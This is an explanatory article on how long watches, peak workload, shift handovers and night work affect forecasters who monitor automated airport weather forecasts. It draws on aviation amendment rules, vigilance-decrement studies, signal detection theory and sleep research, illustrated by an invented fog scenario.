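# Attention lapses at shift handover, under peak workload and on long watches when people monitor automated forecasts

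## What does monitoring an automated forecast involve?

An automated forecast is a prediction that software produces and that stays in force unless a person changes it. Weather offices and control rooms increasingly rely on these forecasts, with someone on duty to watch for when the forecast no longer matches actual conditions. A lapse occurs when this person doesn't notice in time a change they were responsible for noticing. When a lapse does harm, people suspect that the person had been watching for many hours, had too much else to do, or had only just taken over.

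Monitoring airport forecasts is a clear example of the job. An aerodrome forecast, or TAF (from its older name, terminal aerodrome forecast), is a coded forecast of wind, visibility, weather and cloud for one airport, usually for the next 24 hours. Airlines use it to plan fuel and routes. A flight may have to carry enough fuel to reach a second airport if the forecast is for poor conditions. If conditions turn out to be worse than forecast, pilots may arrive and be unable to see the runway.

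Suppose software uses model output to draft the forecast for an airport in a river valley in the eastern United States. At 05:30 UTC on a September night (1:30 a.m. local time), the forecaster sends the draft unchanged. It predicts light and variable wind, visibility above six miles and a clear sky. But the ground cools fast on clear, still nights, and fog can form. Shortly after 06:00 UTC, fog drifts off the river and over the runway.

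### From mismatch to amendment

Alwyn Bakker, an aviation meteorologist at New Zealand's MetService, describes what happens next in an office like his. A program compares each incoming airport observation with the forecast and flags any disagreement large enough to matter. The forecaster then decides whether it will last. Shallow mist that forms around dawn and clears within half an hour needs no action, but fog that has drifted in from elsewhere probably does. To tell them apart, Bakker and his colleagues check pilot reports and webcams, and phone the control tower if necessary. Then they work out what the weather will do next and issue an amendment, which is also how users learn of the change.

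The second step takes the most time. In slides for its forecasters, the US National Weather Service lists the explanations to consider when a forecast and an observation differ widely: the timing was off, the observation is doubtful, the forecast missed the event altogether, or the weather is changing quickly or swinging back and forth. Each explanation calls for a different change to the forecast, though a doubtful observation may require no change.

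The American rules are public and fairly exact. Under the National Weather Service's *Terminal Aerodrome Forecasts* (2024), forecasters amend promptly in two situations. Either conditions that meet the amendment criteria are imminent or have already occurred, and the forecaster expects them to persist for at least 30 minutes; or new information points to a different category of conditions from the one in the forecast, especially one to six hours ahead. The main criteria are these:

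| Element | When to amend |
|---|---|
| Ceiling (height of the lowest cloud layer that hides most of the sky) and visibility | Either one crosses a threshold. Defaults: 200 ft or ½ mile; 600 ft or 2 miles; 1,000 ft or 3 miles; 3,000 ft or 5 miles; also 2,000 ft with visibility of 3 miles or more. Airports may add their own |
| Weather | Thunderstorms, freezing precipitation or ice pellets occur without a forecast, or fail to occur after one |
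| Mean wind | Speed differs from the forecast by 10 knots or more, and the old or new speed is at least 12 knots |
| Gusts | Observed gusts differ from the forecast by 10 knots or more |
| Low-level wind shear outside storms | It occurs without a forecast, or fails to occur after one |

Fog that cuts visibility from more than six miles to a quarter of a mile crosses every visibility threshold at once, so the forecaster doesn't need to consult the table. Under the rule, the forecaster must still predict whether the fog will last for the next 30 minutes. Waiting half an hour to find out misapplies the rule and delays the amendment. The National Weather Service wants amendments issued before conditions reach the criteria, and immediately, even when the next scheduled forecast is less than half an hour away.

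Under the same instruction, forecasters should not "chase the observation" by amending for every small fluctuation. They may leave a forecast alone if it has the trend right and conditions will soon match it again, so a forecaster who sees a mismatch and does nothing may be doing the job properly. Automated sensors make this restraint harder because they are so sensitive that their readings fall outside the amendment limits more often.

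### Detection delay

Detection delay is the time between the moment when someone could first have seen a change and the moment when the monitor acts on it. For the invented airport, it might look like this:

| UTC | Local time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 05:30 | 01:30 | Forecaster sends the scheduled forecast: clear |
| 09:53 | 05:53 | Hourly observation: visibility ten miles, air close to saturation |
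| 10:05 | 06:05 | Airport camera shows fog at one end of the runway |
| 10:12 | 06:12 | Extra observation: visibility a quarter of a mile. Software flags the mismatch |
| 10:21 | 06:21 | Forecaster sees the flag |
| 10:29 | 06:29 | After a call to the tower, she concludes that the fog will last until mid-morning |
| 10:34 | 06:34 | She sends the amendment |
| 11:20 | 07:20 | The window for sending the next scheduled forecast opens |

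The delay is 22 minutes if measured from the extra observation and 29 if measured from the camera image, so anyone who measures such delays has to choose a starting point and justify it. The forecaster had not yet noticed for the first nine of the 22 minutes, and she spent the other thirteen investigating and writing. Only the first nine minutes are a matter of attention, and a record that shows only the time of the amendment can't separate them from the rest.

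If she had never seen the flag, the wrong forecast would have stood until 11:20 at the earliest, 68 minutes after the extra observation. The schedule roughly limits how long a lapse can last, because whoever writes the next forecast has to look at current conditions. American offices issue scheduled forecasts every six hours, so fog that arrived just after one of them could go unmentioned for most of that time. Thirty of the busiest US airports get a routine update every three hours, which halves the time fog could go unmentioned.

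### How watching differs from forecasting

Writing a forecast has a deadline and produces something others can see. In American offices, a forecast is due four times a day, within a twenty-minute window, and people notice if it is missing. A forecaster who cannot produce one and sends an empty forecast must normally explain in writing to the regional operations centre what was missing and what the office tried first.

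On most nights nothing crosses a threshold, and a forecaster monitoring an automated forecast is right to take no action for the full eight hours. Events that matter are rare and can happen at any time. Because doing nothing is the default, a forecaster who has stopped paying attention behaves, for hours, exactly like one who is paying attention and has found nothing wrong.

Users can't tell whether a forecaster has checked a forecast and left it unchanged or hasn't checked it at all. An airline dispatcher who sees no amendment at 06:20 may conclude that the forecaster has checked the airport and found no need for one, when she has not looked at it since 02:00. When observations are missing, the forecaster can add the phrase AMD NOT SKED ("amendment not scheduled"), which warns users to expect no updates before the next routine issue. This helps when a sensor fails but not when the forecaster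 is distracted, because she would have to realize she was distracted to add the phrase.

### How far forecasting is automated in 2026

Automation has changed the balance between these two kinds of work more at some stages than at others. It has gone furthest in the global models, which supply the broad picture forecasters start from. For decades these models have calculated the weather from the laws of physics. Several services now also run machine-learning models, which learn from past weather how the atmosphere changes over time.

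The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put such a model, AIFS, into operation alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) claimed that AIFS outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures and used roughly a thousand times less energy per forecast. A second version became operational on 12 May 2026, with what ECMWF (2026) describes as its first data-driven forecasts of waves and snow cover.

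NOAA, the parent agency of the US National Weather Service, has deployed three models: a machine-learning model, an ensemble version that produces many forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes, and a hybrid that combines this ensemble with the physics-based one. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reported that in early results the machine-learning ensemble gave skilful forecasts 18 to 24 hours further ahead than its predecessor, and the hybrid outperformed both.

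Germany followed on 2 March 2026 with AICON, which delivers a new forecast every three hours. In Deutscher Wetterdienst's announcement, *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes* (2026), the service's vice-president, Renate Hagedorn, says that AI automates the standard products and human advice remains decisive in critical situations. If practice follows that division, people keep the rare and difficult cases, and someone must still notice when one begins.

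According to Meteorological Technology International, the UK Met Office does not use purely AI-based models in its operational forecasts, although it has long used machine learning in the process. The Met Office's *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction* describes such models as still under evaluation.

None of these global models is likely to catch the fog on the hypothetical runway. AICON was trained on analyses spaced 13 kilometres and three hours apart, and a bank of river fog can lie between the points. Bakker starts with model data about that coarse, moves to finer models with a spacing of 800 metres to 4 kilometres, and then applies local knowledge.

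Airport forecasts are only partly automated, and the degree varies by country. American forecasters may let software build a "first guess" from gridded data, but the National Weather Service expects them to edit it for current conditions and local thresholds. In Britain, *A New Process for Producing First Guess TAFs* (Lanyon, Standen and Buchanan, 2020) still described producing the forecasts as a time-consuming manual process. France went further with a related product, airport warnings. A circular from the Service de l'information aéronautique (2019) provided for automatic warnings of freezing fog, rain and drizzle at mainland airports that asked for them, but left forecasters to issue the warnings for seven airports, three of them in Paris.

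The private forecasting firm Telvent DTN used a system that wrote airport forecasts and sent them out on schedule whether or not a meteorologist had edited them (Lennartson and Block, *Creating a Scalable Solution for Producing Quality Terminal Aerodrome Forecasts*). Meteorologists shifted to quality control, and in the first months the share of forecasts they passed without edits rose from under 25% to over 60%.

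Lennartson and Block take the rise as a sign of growing confidence in the software. They may well be right, but the curve would look the same if people had begun to check less carefully. They also report that over three months the automated drafts clearly beat their forecasters in the category of lowest cloud and visibility, which includes dense fog, because the software kept up with changing conditions at every airport. They add that the gap widened as forecasters had more airports to look after. That last claim deserves some caution, because they give no figures for it and were assessing their own company's product. Still, it is an early hint that the number of things to watch matters.

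Weather observations are also being automated. *Automation of Aerodrome Observations*, from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, sets a 2027 deadline for withdrawing the human observers who still supplement the instruments at seven large airports, including Sydney and Melbourne. After that, anyone monitoring an automated forecast there will be comparing it with automated observations.

### The long watch, the busy period and the handover

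In the timeline above the forecaster took nine minutes to see the flag, and each of the three conditions could explain why.

A person monitoring an automated forecast on a night shift at a quiet airport may have been at her desk since ten the previous evening. Her shift demands a great deal of what psychologists call vigilance, which is watching for rare, unpredictable signals over a long period.

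Workload is the demand that all current tasks place on a person's attention. These tasks include keeping the watch, answering the telephone, covering the other airports on the list and writing the next forecast. On the American east coast in summer, the window for the morning forecasts runs from 07:20 to 07:40 local time. An office writes them for all its airports at once, so the preparation falls in the hour or so after dawn, when the fog needs watching.

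At a handover, one person passes a monitoring position, and the responsibility that goes with it, to another. Situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next, is harder to pass on than the display. In the fog case, it means seeing that visibility has dropped, recognising that the fog came off the river, and expecting it to stay until the sun has warmed the ground. The incoming person can see the drop in visibility on the screen, but only the departing colleague may know where the fog came from and how long it is likely to last.

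If the invented office changes shifts at six, with a 15-minute overlap for a briefing, the flag appears at 06:12, while both forecasters are talking. The outgoing forecaster is finishing a night's work, the incoming one has not yet looked at the airport, and the first wave of departures is getting ready to leave. This combination is not unusual, because fog of this kind tends to form late in the night, night shifts usually end around dawn, and passengers like to leave in the morning.

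The overlap also makes lapses hard to explain afterwards. If amendments were slower at six in the morning, the cause could be tiredness, workload or the handover, and the hour alone would not be enough to tell which. No study appears to have timed forecast amendments against shift changes. Researchers have examined the three conditions separately, mostly outside meteorology.

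## Why does detection decline during a long watch?

During the Second World War, British airmen hunting German submarines by radar kept missing contacts that appeared on their screens. In 1943 the air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He studied the operators' working conditions, then reproduced the most monotonous part of the job in a laboratory. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) describes the apparatus, in which a fine line like a clock hand swept over a white background and the observer had to report its rare double jumps.

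A Mackworth clock session usually lasted two hours, with about 12 double jumps in each half-hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. In a modern computer version, Millisecond's *Macworth Clock Vigilance Test*, the marker moves once a second. At that pace, an observer sees 1,800 steps every half-hour, and about one in 150 is a double jump.

Mackworth's observers did best in the first half-hour. By the second, they were missing many more of the double jumps, and detection stayed low for the rest of the watch. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer signals or respond more slowly as a watch goes on. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces curves from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour, always in the same place. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from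 near 70% to just above 50%.

Most of the decline in detection happens early in a watch. With some displays it begins within five minutes, and in one test, where people watch for pictures that stay on the screen slightly too long, it appears within three. If the laboratory curves apply to a forecaster on an eight-hour night shift, most of her decline from time on watch occurs by the end of the first hour, and any effect of lost sleep adds to it.

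People can also become slower to detect signals without missing more of them. In the US Federal Aviation Administration's *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, people watched a simulated radar display. Their performance did not decline at the two lower traffic densities. With 16 targets, the average time to detect a signal grew steadily, mainly because very long delays became more common. *Missed signals and the vigilance decrement*, a thesis, compared a fast stream of events with a slow one. In the fast stream, observers missed more signals as time went on but responded just as quickly to those they noticed. In the slow stream, they still detected most of the signals but took longer and longer to respond.

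Weather observations arrive slowly, so the second pattern may be the one to look for in a forecast office. An audit that checked only whether the forecaster eventually amended each wrong forecast would miss this pattern, because it would count late amendments as successes.

### Failing to see it, or wanting more proof

Suppose a monitor catches 84% of the changes that matter at the start of a watch and 69% towards the end. She may have become worse at seeing them, or she may see them as well as ever but have grown more reluctant to act. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted for this problem around 1960, offers a way to distinguish between these explanations.

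The theory treats each new observation as weak or strong evidence of a possible change that matters. This evidence is noisy: on a webcam, harmless dawn mist can look alarming and the start of a lasting fog can look harmless. Plotting the strength of evidence separately for occasions when nothing was wrong and occasions when something was would produce two bell-shaped curves that partly overlap.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The further apart they are, the better the monitor can tell signals from non-signals. The criterion is the amount of evidence she requires before she reports a signal. Her report is a hit if there is a change and a false alarm if there isn't. In a forecast office, a false alarm means a needless amendment.

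Hits alone can't separate sensitivity from criterion, but hits and false alarms together can. The calculation is short:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. At the start of the watch, with 84% hits and 5% false alarms, d′ is 0.994 − (−1.645), or 2.64. Later, hits fall to 69%, and whether d′ has changed depends on the false alarm rate at that point.

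| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 5% | 2.64 | |
| Later, first possibility | 69% | 1.6% | 2.64 | She demands more evidence |
| Later, second possibility | 69% | 5% | 2.14 | Signals and non-signals look more alike to her |

If false alarms have dropped from 5% to 1.6%, the criterion has moved up by half a standard deviation and the two curves are as far apart as before. If false alarms have stayed at 5%, the curves have moved closer together and the criterion hasn't moved.

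A supervisor who saw only the fall in hits might tell the forecaster to amend sooner. If her criterion has become stricter, this advice returns her to 84% hits, with the same 5% false alarm rate as before. If she has lost sensitivity, she can get back to 84% only by also raising false alarms on about 12.6% of uneventful observations, two and a half times as many as before, and airlines would soon learn to discount her amendments. Lost sensitivity calls for something that makes the signal easier to see, such as a clearer display or a rested colleague, whereas a stricter criterion calls for a change in what she expects or in how serious she thinks a mistake would be.

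But good monitors rarely raise false alarms. One might check 200 uneventful observations in each half of the night and make no needless amendments. A higher criterion in the second half would normally reduce her false alarms, but they can't fall below zero. The formula doesn't work with a rate of zero, so an analyst might substitute 0.25% for both halves. Her calculated d′ then drops from 3.80 to 3.30, the same half-unit loss as in the second case above, whether or not her sensitivity has changed.

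In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) regard the scarcity of false alarms in the classic long watches as a major weakness of vigilance research. They recommend the test with the overlong pictures, in which most pictures last 800 milliseconds and one in ten lasts 1,120. Experimenters can use it to produce the decline several times in one sitting and collect more data. But they acknowledge that false alarms are rare in that test too, and they have yet to show that changing the instructions or rewards would produce enough of them.

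Researchers have disagreed since they began using this method about whether long watches reduce sensitivity (d′) or make observers' criterion for reporting a signal stricter. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that observers became stricter with time on watch while d′ stayed the same. The same year Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reported that d′ fell. John Swets, one of the theory's developers, surveyed the results in 1977 and found a stricter criterion in almost all of them. Sensitivity fell less often, by about 20% when it did.

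In 2016, Thomson and colleagues tried to show that even those losses might be an illusion. They asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals in a stream of other words, and for one group they included animals that don't have four legs. These near misses drew enough false alarms to measure. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers analysed all responses, but when they compared only the targets with the near misses, it held steady and only the criterion shifted. Klein and Feltmate accept the warning but think Thomson and colleagues ignored too much earlier work that points the other way. Their objection seems fair, since one vocabulary task can't settle what happens on every display. Still, the result means that a reported drop in d′ deserves little trust when people raised no false alarms to begin with.

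### Memory and pace

In 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come fast and the observer must also compare what she sees with a standard held in memory.

Parasuraman's first experiment, as Klein and Feltmate recount it, used sounds. In half the tasks, each event was a tone and the signal was a slightly louder tone, which listeners could recognise only by remembering the usual loudness. In the other tasks, each event was a burst of noise and the signal was a burst with a tone inside it, so everything needed for the judgement was present at once. The events came either 15 or 30 times a minute, for three blocks of 15 minutes. Listeners also rated their confidence each time, which gave a better estimate of d′ than yes-or-no answers would have.

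Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations, as they do when the criterion rises. Sensitivity fell only in the fast task that relied on memory. A second experiment used pairs of lights. Sensitivity fell when the signal was a slight dimming of both lights, which required the observer to remember their normal brightness, but not when only one light dimmed and the other served as a comparison.

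In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found losses of sensitivity in most of them, far more widely than Parasuraman's rule allows. Many of those studies may have had the shortage of false alarms just described. But See and colleagues also found that the loss depended on the kind of material. When observers had to compare a physical signal, such as a change in brightness, with a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest pace to about one standard unit at the fastest. For digits and other symbols that they could judge without remembering a standard, it rose from near zero to about half a unit.

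Watching airport forecasts falls at the mild end of both scales. A forecaster responsible for ten airports that report hourly gets a new observation every six minutes on average, whereas the losses Parasuraman identified occurred when events were at most two and a half seconds apart. She reads numbers and codes, and whether she has to rely on memory depends on her screen. If the forecast and the observation are on different pages, she must remember one while she looks at the other. Software that compares the two, like the kind Bakker uses in New Zealand, removes that need. A forecaster's sensitivity would therefore be expected to hold up fairly well over a long watch, while her criterion gradually rises. Nobody seems to have checked this in a weather office.

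### Watching numbers

Most vigilance experiments use flashes, tones and shapes, which are a poor match for a table of visibilities. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley used a closer match in a recent study, *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. Participants saw four three-digit numbers at a time and judged whether the set looked normal or abnormal.

In the cover story, the numbers were activity readings from four computer servers. Readings averaged 490 normally and 510 during an attack, with a standard deviation of 20, so someone who relied on a single reading could reach a d′ of 1.0 at best. Averaging all four halves the noise, which raised the maximum to 2.0. A new set appeared every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes, and one set in five was a signal. The researchers had 180 participants after excluding people who seemed not to have understood the task.

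Gyles and colleagues then fitted a model in which, unlike in the standard theory, the person isn't attending at all on some trials and guesses. Guessing produces a different pattern of errors, because an attentive person makes most of her mistakes when the average is close to the borderline, while someone who is guessing is as likely to be wrong about an obvious case.

Between the first four minutes and the last four, hits fell by about one percentage point and false alarms by slightly less, changes too small to distinguish from zero. But inattention rose from about 5% of trials to 7%. When people guessed, they guessed "attack" 56% of the time, down from 70%. Their estimates of the average became slightly more accurate, which partly made up for the inattention. The criterion stayed just under 499.

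That steady criterion is the most interesting result for forecasting, because in experiments with lights and sounds the criterion nearly always drifts. Gyles and colleagues suggest that their participants could keep it fixed because it was a number. The instructions gave 500 as the dividing line, which is easy to remember. Amendment criteria are also fixed numbers, such as half a mile of visibility. But a forecaster also has to decide whether the fog will last for another 30 minutes, and the screen shows no number for that. If her criterion drifts, it is more likely to drift in that judgement than in comparing visibility with a fixed limit.

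The study can't show that watching data is safe, because it lasted only twelve minutes and one event in five was a signal, while fog appears in fewer observations than that. Other experiments with digits have produced much larger declines. Gyles and colleagues cite one by Victoria Claypoole and others, in which signals made up no more than 2% of events and hits dropped by roughly 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six. They also cite work from 1984 in which detection fell when the rule for spotting a signal was simple and improved when the rule was more complicated, though a later team failed to reproduce the improvement. The tasks differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the rarity of signals is an obvious possible explanation for the larger declines, and the events forecasters watch for are also rare.

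### What gives way?

Psychologists have proposed many explanations for the decline, and four of them bear directly on how to staff an office. The four differ on whether a quiet night or a busy one is more dangerous. Their proponents don't always state predictions for both kinds of night, so the table gives what seems to follow from each explanation.

| Explanation | Quiet watch | Busy watch |
|---|---|---|
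| Depleted resources: watching uses up a limited mental capacity | Slower decline, because there is less to process | Faster decline, with recovery only after rest |
| Underload: monotony puts people on autopilot and their minds wander | Steep decline | Little decline while the work stays varied |
| Rising opportunity cost: attention moves to whatever seems more worthwhile | Steep decline, above all when something better is to hand | Small decline if the extra work is part of the watch, larger if it competes with it |
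| Failing control: capacity is intact, but the person gradually loses the ability to keep it on the task | Attention drifts, though an easy task may survive this | The same drift does more harm, because the task needs the capacity |

Depletion is the most familiar of these explanations and has some evidence behind it. Participants in the server experiment rated the mental effort of monitoring at about 80 out of 100, and in the radar study performance suffered only when there were 16 targets to follow. But depletion doesn't explain why the decline can begin within a few minutes or disappear so easily. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call restored much of what the observer had lost, even though it wasn't a rest. Gyles and colleagues add that their participants showed no sign of becoming less able to tell signal from noise while they were attending, though depletion should reduce that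 ability. A defender of depletion could answer that 12 minutes isn't long enough to exhaust anyone.

The mind-wandering account fits the rise in inattention that Gyles and colleagues found. Their participants were inattentive on about 6% of trials overall, close to the rate at which volunteers in an earlier study said they were thinking about something else when asked at random moments. The radar results are harder to reconcile with this account, because performance held up among the people with the least to watch. The effort rating is also hard to reconcile with it, because someone responding automatically shouldn't find the task exhausting. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, point out that performance also declines in complex and engaging tasks, where nobody could respond automatically.

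The opportunity-cost explanation comes from Robert Kurzban and colleagues, who argued in 2013 that the mind keeps weighing the current task against whatever else it could be doing. After an hour of watching a clear sky, a forecaster has good reason to expect the next ten minutes to be uneventful too, and she has a half-written forecast on the other screen. On this view, her attention shifts because doing something else seems more worthwhile. The theory predicts that raising the stakes should help. Mackworth found that urging observers to be especially attentive made no difference, but this is only limited evidence against the theory because urging doesn't change the consequences of missing a signal for the observer. A proper test would vary what else people could do during the watch, which the experiments described here did not do.

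In the last explanation, proposed by David Thomson and colleagues in 2015, people keep their capacity for attention but get worse at directing it. Staying on a dull task requires constantly suppressing other thoughts, and people become less able to do this over time. This fits the growing share of inattentive trials that Gyles and colleagues found. It fits their other results less well, because a gradual loss of attention should also make people's judgements less sharp while they are still on the task, and those judgements became sharper. If control does fail, it may fail completely for a few seconds and then return.

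A simpler idea helps explain the rising criterion, the most common finding, which these four accounts barely address. In 1978 Angus Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and concluded that people begin a watch expecting more signals than will appear. As they learn the true rate, they adjust until they report signals about as often as signals occur. This may have happened in the server experiment, where half the sets in the practice session were attacks, against one in five in the test, and people became less inclined to guess "attack" during the test.

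A forecaster who trained on case studies of fog and thunderstorms, and then works a month of clear nights, is right to conclude that most alarming webcam images show no real hazard. As a result, she will also need more evidence to be convinced when one does.

Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover every case, and the results so far support them. For slow monitoring of symbols and numbers, though, learned expectation and short spells of inattention explain more of the evidence than exhaustion does. A manager who plans the roster around exhaustion alone will put the extra person on the busy shift and leave one forecaster alone on the quiet night.

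### Is there a fixed limit?

In 2025 Sharpe and Tyndall went further than any of these theories. They argued that perfect vigilance is impossible for people because its limits are built into the brain, and that neither training nor willpower can remove them.

Their article is a commentary with no new data. It combines several lines of research: attention seems to pulse several times a second, the brain networks involved in daydreaming keep becoming active during concentrated work, and the chemical systems that keep people alert can't run at full strength indefinitely. Soldiers and meditators with years of training do better than most people but still have lapses.

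The claim that nobody is perfectly attentive is almost certainly true, but it is too weak to be of much use. A single flicker in attention is enough to prove it, and attention flickers several times a second from the start of a watch. Because the flickers are there from the start, they can't by themselves explain why detection is worse in the second half-hour than in the first. Nor can an office manager use their rhythm to decide how long a person can watch before somebody should take over.

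The evidence doesn't seem to show a fixed limit in that more useful sense, a time after which performance falls whatever the task. The drop may begin within three minutes, as with the overlong pictures, or not appear at all, as on the radar display with few targets. Interruptions can undo it, and caffeine and the stimulant modafinil reduce it but don't eliminate it. Biology does set outer limits, which differ between species. Klein and Feltmate describe jumping spiders whose detection declined over about 12 minutes, much as people's did, and dolphins that kept responding to tones for at least 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with half the brain at a time. Forecasters can't do that, but the comparison doesn't show how many minutes they can watch before their detection declines.

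Sharpe has since softened the position. In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) call it an open question whether a hard limit exists and say that the contrast between hard and soft limits may be too blunt. They still want employers to design work on the assumption that attention will fail. That advice is sound even if there is no fixed limit, because lapses are common and effort doesn't reliably prevent them.

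Sharpe and colleagues' evidence from workplaces needs more careful interpretation. They cite a scoping review that found performance declining within 5 to 15 minutes in military, medical, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding tasks. Many of the effects were very large by a measure called partial eta squared, often above 0.70, and Sharpe and colleagues take this to mean that time on task explains most of the variation in performance. The measure doesn't show that, because it leaves out variation due to other factors in the analysis, which in these designs usually includes differences between people, so a small decline that nearly everyone shares can produce a very high value.

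### Are laboratory declines larger than those at work?

Critics of this research have long suspected that laboratory conditions cause part of the decline. Volunteers spend an hour pressing a button for a task that means nothing to them, while people doing a real job have experience, colleagues and a reason to care. Sharpe and colleagues concede that experienced operators can sometimes compensate by using their knowledge of the situation, and that laboratory findings don't always apply elsewhere.

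The critics are probably right about the size of the decline, and Mackworth's results help to explain why. Telephone calls and feedback on performance both reduced the decline in his experiments, and a working office has plenty of calls and some feedback. By the same reasoning, the laboratory result applies best to the hours most like the laboratory, when one person sits alone at three in the morning with a clear sky and a forecast that the software has already written. Automation tends to produce more of those hours. How well people check reliable software in a busy office is a separate question.

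Detection may also decline only slightly over a shift because it was already low at the start. Laboratory observers get 24 or 30 signals an hour so that experimenters can collect enough data, while many airports rarely have even one a week. If people match their reports to the rate of signals they expect, a monitor at work may begin the shift with a criterion as strict as the one laboratory observers reach after an hour. Her detection would then hardly decline during the night, but she would still miss a larger share of signals than they do. Field studies that report only the change over a shift can't rule this out.

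Researchers knew about the problem early on. In the 1970s Harry Jerison recalled a conversation with the psychologist Don Norman, who thought experimenters should alter their tasks so that observers would raise more false alarms and signal detection theory would work properly. Jerison disagreed, arguing that people on watch seldom raise false alarms and that a task that made them do so might no longer test vigilance. Both had a point, because the experiments that measure sensitivity best are the least like a night shift, and a real night shift usually has too few signals and false alarms to measure it.

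This problem is easier to overcome in aviation weather than in most jobs. In many control rooms, a signal that everyone missed leaves no trace, but airport instruments record when visibility crossed a threshold whether or not a forecaster was looking, and every amendment is timestamped. Several years of these records from many airports would include enough late, missed and needless amendments to show whether forecasters grow slower or stricter as a watch goes on. To tell slow noticing from slow deciding, offices would also have to record when the forecaster first opened the flag.

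## How do night work and long shifts affect a monitor?

When the fog flag appears at 06:12, the forecaster on the invented night shift may have been watching her screens for 40 minutes since her last cup of tea. She has been at work for just over eight hours, and her body is near the end of its biological night. Her time at the screens, her hours at work and her body clock can each affect her attention. All three advance together on an ordinary night shift, so their effects are hard to separate.

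| Clock | What tends to happen as it runs | What resets it |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the current watch | Detection falls, mostly in the first half-hour | A break or an interruption, at least partly |
| Hours into the shift | Tiredness builds up from working and from staying awake | Sleep |
| Time of day | Alertness sinks towards dawn, then recovers | Nothing within one night, because the body clock shifts slowly |

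The time since a shift began is only a rough guide to how long someone has been awake. Two forecasters may both start at ten in the evening, one having got up at eight that morning and the other at four in the afternoon. By 06:12 the first has been awake for about 22 hours and the second for about 14.

### Sleep pressure and the body clock

Since the 1980s, sleep researchers have explained sleepiness with the two-process model. One process is sleep pressure, which builds up while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The other is the circadian rhythm, the body clock's cycle of about 24 hours, which light keeps aligned with day and night.

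In the 1984 version of the model, sleep pressure rises towards a ceiling, and each hour awake adds less than the hour before. For someone who wakes with no sleep pressure at all, the share of the ceiling reached after t hours is:

S = 1 − e^(−t/18.2)

That gives a sleep pressure of 36% after 8 hours awake, 58% after 16 and 73% after 24. These figures are only illustrative. Dijk (2026) points out in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* that estimates of how fast sleep pressure builds depend on which brain waves researchers measure.

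Sleep pressure builds while people are awake, but they don't grow steadily drowsier through the day because the body clock counteracts it, most strongly in the evening according to Dijk. This support fades overnight and is weakest before dawn, when sleep pressure is already high. A forecaster who feels fine when she starts work at 10 p.m. can therefore infer very little from that about how she will feel at 5 a.m.

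The two processes also interact. Dijk describes brain function at six in the morning as badly impaired in people who have been awake for 20 to 25 hours, but fairly well preserved in those who have been awake for 5 to 10. The forecaster who got up at eight in the morning has been awake for 20 to 25 hours by the time the fog arrives. Her colleague who slept until four in the afternoon has been awake for more than 10 hours, but well under 20.

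To separate the effects of time awake and body-clock time, researchers use a method called forced desynchrony. Volunteers live in a laboratory on "days" much longer or shorter than 24 hours. Their body clocks can't adjust, so over time the researchers can test them after few and many hours awake at different points in the body's cycle. In *Young adults are more vulnerable to chronic sleep deficiency*, volunteers had more attention lapses the longer they had been awake, and body-clock time had a separate effect. The task was the same at every session, so changes in workload can't explain the difference. The younger volunteers also had more lapses than the older ones, which is a reason for offices to be cautious about assigning night shifts to their newest recruits.

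### Why lapses matter more than averages

Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Association between Working Hours with Vigilance and Executive Function*, tested 51 intensive care nurses in Zhengzhou, China, who worked 12-hour shifts. Each nurse took a three-minute test before a day shift and a night shift, and again after 4, 8 and 12 hours of each. During the test, a red circle turned green about 30 times at unpredictable moments, and the nurse pressed a key as fast as she could each time. The researchers counted any response slower than half a second as a lapse.

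| | Before the shift | After 4 hours | After 8 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reaction, day shift | 365 ms | 370 ms | 367 ms | 367 ms |
| Average reaction, night shift | 362 ms | 365 ms | 374 ms | 374 ms |
| Median lapses, day shift | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Median lapses, night shift | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

With both shifts combined, lapses rose significantly after 8 and 12 hours (p = 0.005), while average reaction time did not change significantly (p = 0.078). Jing and colleagues conclude that lapses increased on both day and night shifts. Their medians rise only at night, but the difference between the two shifts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.216). With 51 nurses and such a short test, the study leaves open whether lapses increase on day shifts as well as at night.

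The average barely changed, partly because Jing and colleagues excluded lapses from it. It therefore measures how fast the nurses responded when they were paying attention, which was about the same after 12 hours as at the start. The frequency of late responses did change.

When someone monitors forecasts, the late responses do the damage. Suppose a forecaster sees 19 out of 20 flags within one minute and the twentieth after an hour. Her average response time is just under four minutes, which looks respectable even though one airport had a wrong forecast for an hour. Her supervisor would learn more from her slowest few responses than from the average.

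Lapses on this test matter because they suggest that attention is cutting out for short periods. A half-second delay in itself makes no difference when watching for fog. How much harm these gaps in attention do depends partly on the display. A flag that stays on the screen until someone acknowledges it will still be there when the forecaster's attention returns, but darkness or cloud may by then have hidden a bank of fog that showed briefly on a webcam. It is unknown how many half-second lapses correspond to one late amendment.

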